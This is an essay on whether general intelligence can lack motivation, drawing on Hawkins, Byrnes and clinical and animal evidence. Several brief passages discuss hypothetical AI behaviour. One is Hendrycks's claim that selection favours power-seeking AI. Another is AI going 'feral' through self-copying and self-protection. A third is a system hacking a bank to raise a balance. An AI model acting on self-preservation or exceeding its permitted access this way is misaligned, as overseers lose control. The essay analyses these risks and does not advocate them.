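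Hawkins argues that the neocortex can learn about the world without wanting anything, much as a map can help people reach a destination without having goals of its own. He thinks the desire to live comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence, since the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring too. In his view, a machine copy of the neocortex would understand the world without caring whether anyone switched it off. He says it could not give itself a desire to live, just as a computer could not add a new component to its own processor.

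In the same interview, however, Hawkins says that a complete intelligent machine needs a physical or virtual body and safeguards, and that "It has to have some sort of goals". The designers of an intelligent car, for example, would have to specify what matters in driving. He claims that goals don't arise from the model itself, so someone has to add them. But he also describes a copy of the neocortex that learns what people tell it to learn and answers their questions. If such a system is possible, it would have no goals, because its users would supply the problems.

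Hawkins's account of learning makes it harder to accept that learning can be separated from motivation. He says that brains learn mainly through movement. People get to know a new house by walking from room to room, and a program could explore the internet in a similar way by following links. While the learner's model is still incomplete, something has to determine where to look next.

Hawkins's own designs for AI include a mechanism for proposing goals. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes modules that learn models of objects and also propose goal states, partly to reduce their uncertainty. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports on Monty, a working program built on these principles. Each of Monty's learning modules contains a "Goal State Generator", which can influence the system's movements. If a module's observations fit both a mug and a tin can,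 it might propose moving a sensor to where the mug's handle would be.

Such goals are represented outcomes that guide action, though they are nothing like hunger or the wish to live, and they arise in the same modules that build the map. A learner that gathers its own evidence therefore seems to need at least some modest goals about what to examine, but one that people supply with data might not.

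### Intelligence as a means

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended a related view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and argue that it supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself. They say intelligence helped our ancestors dominate others, as horns help some animals, but doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

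Some argue that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that evolution built those aims into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so on this view they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males compete for dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

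These examples separate intelligence from only one particular goal. A female elephant that never fights for rank still looks for food and protects her calves, so elephants are not evidence that an intelligent animal could have no goals. The point about natural selection also covers survival, but it still rules out only the goals that evolution would have installed. Zador and LeCun's own definition of intelligence requires some goal. They leave open whether the system has to adopt that goal as its own or can carry out a task that a person sets.

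The claim that AI has escaped natural selection is also disputed. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection acts on AI systems. According to a standard definition by Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems differ, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and later versions inherit many of their features. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems that seek power.

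Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people control which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding, and have deliberately made a few breeds more aggressive. Selection by people who can plan ahead therefore need not produce selfishness. The result depends on what they select for, and a domesticated system built for war could still be very dangerous.

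Boudry and Friederich discuss at length one limit of the comparison, that engineers often don't understand how their systems work inside. They reply that breeders managed without knowing anything about DNA, although some breeding experiments went wrong. They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, selection would probably favour those that protect themselves.

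So machine intelligence can lack a survival instinct, but only while people control which systems get copied. Domestication also shows the difference between replacing motivation and removing it. Breeders have greatly changed what dogs want, yet every breed still gets hungry, because a dog that never did would starve. AI developers don't face that restriction, but the example of dogs doesn't show how far they could go in removing motivation. Boudry and Friederich set aside a separate, non-evolutionary argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself.

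### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the brain has a general-purpose learning part, but draws its boundary differently and describes the rest of the brain more fully. Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum. He thinks these regions "learn from scratch", meaning their output is useless to a newborn animal and improves with experience. The rest, which he calls the steering subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly inborn.

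Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that contains the rules for particular forms. The subsystem consists of many specific instructions, such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps". When an animal is short of food, the steering subsystem makes it feel hungry, reduces its fertility and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food. These rewards determine what the learning subsystem learns to do. Byrnes points out that in machine learning, too, the same algorithm can master chess or Go depending on its data and reward signal.

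Each subsystem has its own access to the senses. In mammals, the visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, and the superior colliculus, the mammalian version of the lamprey's tectum, belongs to the steering subsystem. Byrnes explains why an animal needs both. A mouse should run from a growing dark shape overhead the first time it sees one, so its genes have to connect a detector for such shapes to the circuit for running away. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise the shape, but the mouse's experience determines which neurons do so. The genes cannot specify a connection to those neurons in advance, so the detector has to be in an inborn circuit.

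Abstract ideas pose the same difficulty in reverse. People can be ashamed of a mistake they made in front of a colleague, but no inborn circuit contains the concept of a colleague. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's solution, a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors and expects to be mainly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem.

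Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections from neurons whose activity helps to predict laughter grow stronger, and the others weaken. Over the years, the assessor learns to respond to increasingly abstract patterns, until an awkward remark can make an adult laugh even though the hypothalamus has no circuit for awkward remarks. Signals therefore travel in both directions, because the steering subsystem trains the assessors and the assessors let learned ideas activate inborn responses.

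Some evidence from animals fits this account. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it learned from an older bird. This error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward depends on a learned memory and on the social setting, as we would expect if learned patterns feed into the calculation of reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, so even a small brain can have many separate training signals. The *Asterisk* essay nonetheless describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

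### Two parts without a "lizard brain"

Dividing the brain into inborn drives and flexible learning may sound like the "triune brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that evolution added three layers in sequence: a reptilian brain, a limbic system for emotion, and the neocortex. Byrnes calls the theory "rubbish" because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three, including a pallium. Lampreys have both a pallium and a hypothalamus, which supports him on this. Hawkins still speaks of an "old brain" and a "new brain".

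Byrnes keeps the two-part division but drops the claim that one part is older. On his account, early vertebrates had simple learning and steering subsystems, and both have become more complex since. He thinks the learning subsystem had to grow enormously to produce recognisably intelligent behaviour, and cites figures for the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which contains the cortex and striatum. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

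| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume | Volume of telencephalon for each unit of the remaining brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
| Some parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |

Parrots make this pattern more convincing, because their telencephalon expanded separately from that of apes. But six kinds of animal are a small sample, and the telencephalon matches the learning subsystem only roughly. For example, it excludes the cerebellum, which Byrnes includes in that subsystem. The figures suggest more intelligence requires more machinery for learning. They don't show that the machinery would work by itself, and Byrnes says both subsystems are essential to human intelligence.

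### Which drives does a learner need?

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever general intelligence requires. His candidates are drives for curiosity and for attending to certain things, such as human language, and signals that help set up the learning subsystem's structure. He puts a question mark after each candidate and suspects that both drives might be needed only early in training.

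Category B covers everything else in the human steering subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the social instincts. Byrnes argues that the social instincts cannot be essential, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual ones but can still master science and carry out elaborate plans. An AI that could do everything such a person can do would clearly count as an AGI.

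This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the usual set of social drives, but weaker evidence about drives in general. Byrnes notes that sociopaths still have some social instincts, such as an interest in manipulating people, and they also get hungry and feel pain. Evidence that intelligence can do without some drives doesn't show that it can do without all of them.

Category C contains drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects AI developers to use these drives because they are easy to program and work well at first. He considers them dangerous because a sufficiently capable system might increase the bank balance by hacking into the bank.

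If Byrnes is right, most of the motivational circuitry that vertebrates share is unnecessary for general intelligence. An AGI could lack fear of predators and the urge to mate, and have quite different drives instead. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on the conservation of the whole system. But Byrnes's theory still starts every learner with at least a few drives, so it doesn't show that general intelligence can do without motivation altogether.

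### Something has to rank the plans

Hawkins and Byrnes disagree most sharply about what happens when someone uses the map. Hawkins illustrates the relation between the two parts of the brain with an imaginary conversation, in which the old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that there is food in two places, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. It describes both routes with equal calm. The old brain associates tigers with danger and rejects the second route.

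Byrnes calls the part that accepts or rejects plans the "Judge". In this story, the map contains both routes, along with countless useless ones, and nothing in it makes one better than another. An intelligent machine that acts needs a Judge too, and Byrnes objects that Hawkins says very little about how to build one. Byrnes writes that "A cortex by itself was never the plan", so it is little comfort that a cortex by itself would be harmless.

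Designing a Judge is difficult because, in Byrnes's view, a Judge that understood the world would need motivation of its own, which would raise the same problem again. Suppose instead that the Judge is simple and the machine's task is to build a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen generator, the generator needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. A simple Judge has no concept of lubricant, so it can rate plans for finding some only if approval spreads backwards from the colony to the generator, the gear and finally the lubricant. The machine has then learned a whole set of goals that nobody wrote into it.

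Byrnes also thinks Hawkins is inconsistent about where human goals come from. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values by itself. Later, he says that "we" are the intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". Byrnes argues that a model without goals could not hope for a better future or resent the old brain for spoiling it. He concludes that all motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem.

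The Judge objection is convincing about machines that pursue long projects on their own, but it is a weaker argument against the possibility of goal-free general intelligence. A satnav ranks thousands of routes, but the driver chooses the destination and can change it. A generally intelligent system might likewise rank solutions by a standard supplied with each request, and have no standard of its own between requests. The Judge might also be a network that recognises good plans without wanting anything. Byrnes also doubts that general intelligence can be goal-free because a system may need rewards even to direct its own thinking.

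### Many neurons or many kinds of neuron

Recent maps of the mouse brain provide physical evidence for a division like the one Byrnes proposes. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compared the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types, which they took from an atlas that sorts cells by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum have the most types.

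They describe the relationship with power laws, in which the number of neuron types in a region with *N* neurons is roughly proportional to *N*^*b*. They say that *b* is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, so types increase faster. With invented values, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if *b* were 0.5, and 1,000 times as many if *b* were 1.5. A relationship with *b* above 1 can only hold over a limited range, because a region cannot have more types of neuron than it has neurons.

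Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to the two subsystems' jobs. The cortex can use much the same circuit for vision, language and mathematics because most of what it does depends on what it has learned. A larger cortex needs more copies of that circuit, which may be why the human cortex could grow to twice the size of the chimpanzee's in only six million years. Inborn behaviours, by contrast, each need their own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itching and nausea by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem.

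The cell counts are good evidence that these regions are built differently. They are weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because any account in which the hypothalamus and brainstem do many specialised jobs would predict many types of cell there. The thalamus is hard for the theory to explain, because it is among the most varied regions but the cortex depends on it for sensory information. The paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

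Counting cell types also cannot show whether the learning subsystem would work without the steering subsystem, because two systems can have very different parts whether or not one depends on the other. Chen and Macosko call the two subsystems "tightly coupled" and say that the steering subsystem provides the goal.

However, Chen and Macosko's own example from AI suggests that a learner may need little steering. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level, developed all of its strategy from a reward function that gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chen and Macosko argue that animals need a far more complicated reward function because they face many dangers and cannot start again after a fatal mistake. If so, the great variety of cells in the steering subsystem serves survival, and a machine that doesn't have to survive could manage with a much simpler reward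 function. But AlphaZero still had a reward signal, and it plays only board games.

### One loop through both parts

The most serious anatomical objection to separating learning from motivation concerns the basal ganglia. In mammals, many parallel loops run from the cortex through the striatum, pallidum and thalamus and back. Some neuroscientists think these loops select thoughts in much the same way as they select movements. On that view, each selection partly determines what the cortex processes next, so the basal ganglia do more than use a map the cortex has already finished.

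Chen and Macosko place the striatum in the learning subsystem and the pallidum in the steering subsystem, so their boundary cuts each loop between the striatal neurons of the direct pathway and the output neurons they inhibit. An engineer who copied only the learning side would have a circuit that prepares choices but lacks the part that carries them out.

Byrnes accepts that the cortex and striatum work closely together, which is why he puts both in the learning subsystem. On his account, the cortex stores the idea of being out of debt, and the striatum stores the wish to be out of debt. He considers the calculation of reward to be separate. A learner that starts with no knowledge has nothing in it to make friendship good and a lion's attack bad, so those values have to come from outside it.

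This reply is reasonable, and it fits how engineers build reinforcement learning systems, where the reward function is usually separate code. But making it means conceding a good deal to the objection, because the striatum, one of the best-documented parts of the motivational circuitry that lampreys and humans share, is here part of the learner. Byrnes's boundary therefore runs through the conserved circuitry, rather than between that circuitry and intelligence. Hawkins's map, which includes only the neocortex, leaves out parts that Byrnes thinks a complete learning system needs.

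The loop also makes removal harder to test than replacement. If a surgeon could silence every reward signal from an adult's steering subsystem without harming anything else, the striatum would still contain preferences left by earlier rewards, and the person might go on acting on them for some time. If the person could still think clearly, that would show that intelligence can outlast its source of motivation, but not that it could have developed without one.

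## What survives when motivation fails in animals and people?

Strokes and poisons sometimes destroy part of a person's motivational circuitry, and geneticists have bred mice that cannot make dopamine. These cases are better evidence of what the circuitry is for than evolutionary conservation is, because they can separate its role in intelligence from its role in survival. When other people feed a patient who has lost the drive to eat, doctors can see whether the patient has also lost the ability to think.

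Abilities that survive damage to motivational circuitry are more informative than abilities that disappear. If an ability survives, the missing part was not necessary for it, at least in that adult. A lost ability is weaker evidence, because the rest of the brain may have developed to rely on the missing part, even if a brain that developed differently could do without it. None of the cases is a clean test, though, because no injury or mutation has removed all of an animal's motivation and nothing else.

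### Rats that learned a maze before it contained food

The least invasive intervention is to withhold the reward without altering the animal. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tried this at Berkeley in 1930, when many of their colleagues believed that animals learn only what reward reinforces. Once a day, they ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on (Ormrod, 2008).

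The rats that never found food improved somewhat, as did the late-rewarded rats while the maze was empty. Once food appeared, the late-rewarded rats' errors dropped so sharply that they overtook the rats that had found food from the start. The late-rewarded rats could hardly have learned 14 turns from a meal or two, so they must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food and begun to use that knowledge when there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

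*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) notes that latent learning occurred whether or not doors in the maze stopped rats from retracing their steps. What the rats did before the reward arrived, such as exploring the maze or only getting used to confinement, affected how well they learned later.

It is less certain how detailed the rats' knowledge was. Tolman came to believe that rats form a "cognitive map", and in 1946 he and his colleagues tested whether 56 rats would take a new shortcut when the familiar path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of that experiment and its successors, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence for shortcutting. But latent learning doesn't need a full map, because a rat could do well in Tolman and Honzik's maze by knowing which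 turn follows which.

The rats were hungry throughout, which matters more for the question about goals. In 1940, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt partly addressed this problem by training rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. The only reward during training was a return to the home cage. When the researchers later made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry ones tended to go to the food and the thirsty ones to the water.

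An animal can therefore learn a fact before it has the drive that makes the fact useful. But these rats had to move through the maze to learn it, and they all had some reason to move, whether curiosity or a wish to get out.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

In a much harsher intervention, reported in 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter engineered mice whose dopamine neurons lacked tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to make dopamine. They kept the enzyme working in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related messenger without which most mice die before birth. The pups seemed normal at first, but within a few weeks they stopped eating and hardly moved, and without treatment they starved.

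Mice that lacked dopamine began moving and eating within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine. Daily injections let them grow almost normally. Their dopamine neurons looked normal, as did most features of the striatal cells those neurons supply. Zhou and Palmiter concluded that mice need dopamine to move and feed, but not to build the circuits that control these behaviors.

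Each dose wears off, so researchers can test the same mouse with and without dopamine. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues used these mice to distinguish liking a reward, learning where it is, and wanting it enough to go and get it. They put food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. A mouse without dopamine barely moves, so it's hard to find out what it knows. The researchers therefore gave some of the mice caffeine, which got them moving without restoring their dopamine.

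The mice on caffeine learned where the food was, which became clear in a later test after L-DOPA had restored their dopamine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine but need it to seek them out. This goes further than Tolman's result because the mice's own motivational chemistry was missing while they learned.

There are two reasons for caution. Caffeine blocks receptors that interact with dopamine receptors in the striatum, so it may have partly stood in for dopamine. The mice also needed regular L-DOPA to stay alive, and the dopamine it restored after a session might have helped store the memory. Jonathan Fadok and colleagues found in 2009 that mice without dopamine failed to learn that a cue predicted a shock, but did learn it if they received L-DOPA immediately after training. Dopamine's role in learning seems to depend on what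 the animal is learning.

These mice still had some drives. They had a hypothalamus, and in other experiments mice without dopamine preferred sugar water to plain water. But they had lost much of the link between valuing something and pursuing it. This is a problem for arguments that treat motivational circuitry as a single unit, because an animal can keep learning when one of the most conserved components fails. However, choosing between two arms of a maze requires far less than general intelligence, and mice cannot report what is going on in their minds.

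### People who do nothing until someone asks

People can report a loss of motivation. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes a range of disorders from apathy, in which people do less than they used to, to akinetic mutism, in which they are awake but hardly move or speak. Some patients can talk about their plans but cannot start them. In auto-activation deficit, also called athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation, the plans themselves seem to be missing.

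The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first cases in the early 1980s. One man had reacted badly to a wasp sting, and another patient had breathed carbon monoxide. Each appeared to have damage to the pallidum on both sides of the brain. In 1984, Laplane's group reported three patients who were inert unless prompted but scored normally on intelligence tests. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients who had lost their drive and kept their intellect, although they also behaved in some ways like people with frontal lobe damage.

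*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes two men with tiny strokes in both caudate nuclei, which are part of the striatum. One, a 64-year-old retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any, and ate dishes he had once disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. He was not sad or anxious. His test results were normal, apart from moderate difficulty on tests of frontal lobe function.

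The other man was a university professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning. In more than seven years of appointments, he never began a conversation. He sat in silence until the neurologist spoke, then answered briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. His memory was intact and his intellectual functioning was high.

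A third group in Marseille found the same condition in people poisoned by carbon monoxide. One of them, a 19-year-old woman, lay down under a parasol on a beach and was badly sunburnt hours later because she had not moved with the shade. According to the doctors' account, which Habib quotes, these patients carried out an activity correctly if prompted strongly enough, but tended to stop when the prompting ended.

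These patients come closer than any other people to a system without goals, but they still had some. The professor told Habib, "I do things just because I ought to", so he still had a sense of duty that got him out of bed and sometimes into a lecture room. Several of Laplane's patients developed compulsions, and one had to count until he reached a multiple of nine.

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested what had gone wrong by comparing 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the researchers told them to. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and roughly indicates emotional response.

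The two groups responded similarly to instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But people with auto-activation deficit did not adjust their grip to the amount at stake, whereas people with Parkinson's did. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected action from the evaluation of rewards. Thirteen people per group is too few to rule out small differences, and people with Parkinson's are not a healthy comparison group. Still, the result resembles Robinson's in mice. People with auto-activation deficit seem to have registered what the money was worth, but its value did not affect their grip, although instructions did.

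### Normal intelligence without the incentive to learn

The most detailed evidence of what happens to learning comes from a single patient. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the inner pallidum on both sides. His verbal and non-verbal IQ were normal, but he had lost his job, had not bothered to claim unemployment benefit, and spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

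KD and 19 healthy men watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to look at a target once it was green. The prize fell from about £1.50 for a look that coincided with the green light to about 20 pence for one 200 milliseconds later. Since people need roughly 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, anyone who wanted a large prize had to guess when the light would change and risk a 10-pence fine for looking too soon.

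The healthy men guessed often, and more often as the session went on. On average, 42 per cent of their eye movements were early. Only 8 per cent of KD's were, and that share did not rise over 500 trials. In another session, an hour after a single dose of L-DOPA, his early movements rose from 14 per cent in the first 100 trials to 43 per cent in the last 100. Six of the healthy men also did a second session, without the drug, and showed no such change.

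KD might have learned in the first session that guessing was rewarded but not cared enough to do it, which would be latent learning in a person. But Tolman and Honzik's rats improved abruptly once they had a reason to, while KD improved gradually, which looks more like someone learning the strategy for the first time. If so, a person can have a normal IQ and still fail to learn from rewards that almost anyone else would learn from. This is only one man, and the task concerns the timing of eye movements, but his case is a reason not to read too much into IQ scores.

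Intelligence tests are also unusually favourable to people with this condition, because the tester supplies the problem, says what would count as an answer and waits for one. Nobody does this outside the clinic, and the professor, who had lost the tendency to set himself problems, did not use his abilities there. If general intelligence is a capacity to learn and solve problems, an unused capacity still counts.

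Prompting doesn't always make up for lost motivation. In *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, D'Ippolito, Spinelli and colleagues (2023) asked people with severe brain injuries to press a key according to the middle item in a row, such as a letter or a pointing hand. The five apathetic patients missed significantly more trials than the others, despite explicit instructions. Only two of the five had been classified with auto-activation deficit, so the result may not apply to that condition.

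### Is reasoning really spared?

Several patients with auto-activation deficit did badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. The cards show coloured shapes in varying numbers, and the patient has to sort them by a hidden rule. The tester says only whether each choice is right, and sometimes changes the rule without warning. The test demands more initiative than most because the patient has to come up with possible rules, try them and abandon them.

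In *Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome*, De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008) describe a 78-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged the thalamus on both sides and the right putamen, another part of the striatum. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose brain had been starved of oxygen after a heroin overdose. Both patients took versions of Raven's matrices, a test in which a person works out which piece completes a pattern. The table compares their results with those of Habib's two patients.

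| Patient | General reasoning | Card sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer (Habib) | Overall results in the normal range | Moderately impaired |
| Professor (Habib) | High level of intellectual functioning | Did not find the first rule in 50 trials |
| Woman of 78, after seven months (De Witte and colleagues) | Raven's matrices: 95th percentile | Found no rules in 64 trials |
| LD, after 15 months (Riveros and colleagues) | Raven's matrices: 99, where 100 is average | Found 2 rules, where about 5 is normal |

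The patterns in Raven's matrices are new to the person taking the test, so the scores show that these patients had kept more than a store of facts. But a defender of the argument can point to the right-hand column. The patients can solve a problem that someone states fully, and they often fail when they have to discover what matters. We would expect roughly this if Jaeger and his colleagues were right that a system that wants nothing cannot tell what is relevant.

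The failures could also result from separate damage to nearby circuits. The loops through the basal ganglia that support planning and flexible thinking run close to the ones that support motivation, so a stroke or a lack of oxygen can easily damage both. If loss of drive caused the poor card sorting, the two problems should appear and disappear together, but either could recover without the other if they came from separate injuries.

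LD's drive recovered first. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75 per cent. He began to choose films and go shopping, and he reported dreaming again. His card sorting hardly changed, from two rules to three, and his score on Raven's matrices was 92, slightly lower than when he had been almost inert. Habib describes the opposite course in a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and abstract reasoning were poor at first and recovered over a year, but he remained as passive as before and said he had no thoughts.

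LD's memory also shows why a deficit that looks motivational may not be. On a word-learning test after 15 months, he recalled only 15 words without help, compared with a normal score of about 39. Hints raised his total to 40, close to the normal 46, which suggested that he had learned the words but lacked the drive to search for them. But after his drive returned, he still recalled only 13 without help.

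Riveros and colleagues point to other patients who had one problem without the other, and they attribute the difference to where the damage was. Damage to the lower, or ventral, parts of the striatum and pallidum mainly affects motivation, whereas damage to the upper parts mainly affects planning and flexibility. However, they had only a few cases, and LD had other injuries, including a shrunken hippocampus. Laplane and colleagues found low activity in the prefrontal cortex in brain scans of seven of their eight patients, so a single disturbance might have affected both drive and planning. But De Witte and colleagues' patient failed the card-sorting test completely, even though they found no sign of reduced blood flow in her cortex.

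Studies of larger groups of people with Parkinson's disease provide little evidence about whether losing motivation impairs thought. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review in which 14 studies found a correlation between apathy and cognitive performance, though some others found none. But Parkinson's damages many systems at once, so the patients in whom it has spread furthest are likely to have both more apathy and worse cognition, even if neither causes the other.

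The cases with preserved intellect are also a biased sample, because doctors are more likely to publish striking cases. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a survey of reported patients, found abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and in 10 per cent of those with damage to the putamen or pallidum. Nobody knows how often people who lose their drive keep their intelligence. But a few well-documented cases are enough to show that it can happen, and the professor, KD and the woman with the high score on Raven's matrices are good evidence that much of adult reasoning can survive a loss of drive.

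### High test scores and bad decisions

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. This region helps people evaluate options and has strong connections with the striatum and the amygdala. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost much of this region in an operation to remove a tumour. His intelligence was well above average, and he passed the card-sorting test that the professor had failed.

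He nevertheless lost his savings in a business venture with a partner others had warned him about, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing the seating, menus and management of restaurants without choosing one. Another of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, but agreed at once when Damasio told him to come on the second one.

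Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. He argued that past experience attaches bodily feelings to the options we consider, and that these feelings rule out most of the bad ones before we begin to reason. Without them, a person can list the options and their consequences but cannot settle on one. This is close to Byrnes's point that a map needs a Judge. If Damasio was right, emotion and motivation are part of practical intelligence, and IQ tests do not measure the part these patients lost.

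In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task to study the problem in the laboratory. The player draws 100 cards from four decks and tries to win as much play money as possible. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry heavy fines, so the player loses an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller fines, and the player gains an average of $250 over ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the better decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the worse ones.

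In a further experiment in 1997, researchers also measured skin conductance and regularly asked the players what they knew. Healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, apparently before they could explain why. The patients did not develop this warning response. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

The gambling task is a harder case for the goal-free view than EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant. That choice depends on a person's own preferences, so someone with weak preferences is bound to struggle. In the gambling task, the experimenters supplied the goal, and the patients still did badly.

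Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the explanation in 2004. They gave healthy people the same task but questioned them in more detail. When they chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices, and they often knew the best strategy before they consistently followed it. Given these results, explaining how healthy people succeed doesn't require unconscious bodily signals.

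Maia and McClelland did not test patients, so their criticism does not change the finding that patients made bad decisions. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation for those decisions. In the original task, the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble revising a preference once the losses began, rather than lacking emotional guidance altogether.

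On either explanation, evaluating outcomes plays a larger part in solving problems, including problems set by someone else, than Hawkins's image of a neutral map allows. It doesn't follow that the solver needs goals of its own. Damasio's patients had plenty of goals, and EVR went into business because he wanted to, but they had trouble using the results of past choices to rank present ones. Someone else could supply the standard for that ranking, as with a satnav.

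The patients from Paris and Marseille, on the other hand, had few goals of their own but could still reason when asked. Comparing the two kinds of patient suggests that adult intelligence depends more on being able to evaluate options than on wanting anything between tasks. The evidence is thin in places, since the groups were small, had different injuries and took different tests.

### Keeping intelligence and developing it

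All these patients had grown up with their motivation intact. The professor had spent decades getting up at three in the morning to work, and he kept what he had learned. His case shows that a person can stay highly intelligent after losing most of his drive, but it cannot show whether a child born without drive would have become intelligent.

There is reason to think the child would be much worse off. Young children learn by reaching for things, asking questions and practising, and people without motivation do little of this. Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, left 14 people with frontotemporal dementia and 14 healthy people in an unfamiliar waiting room for seven minutes and encouraged them to look around. The healthy people explored first and then settled into an activity. The patients were mostly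 inactive, and explored less efficiently when they did explore. Dementia impairs much besides motivation, so the cause is uncertain. But an infant who explored that poorly every day would miss most of what young children learn, a far greater loss than an adult suffers by not exploring a waiting room.

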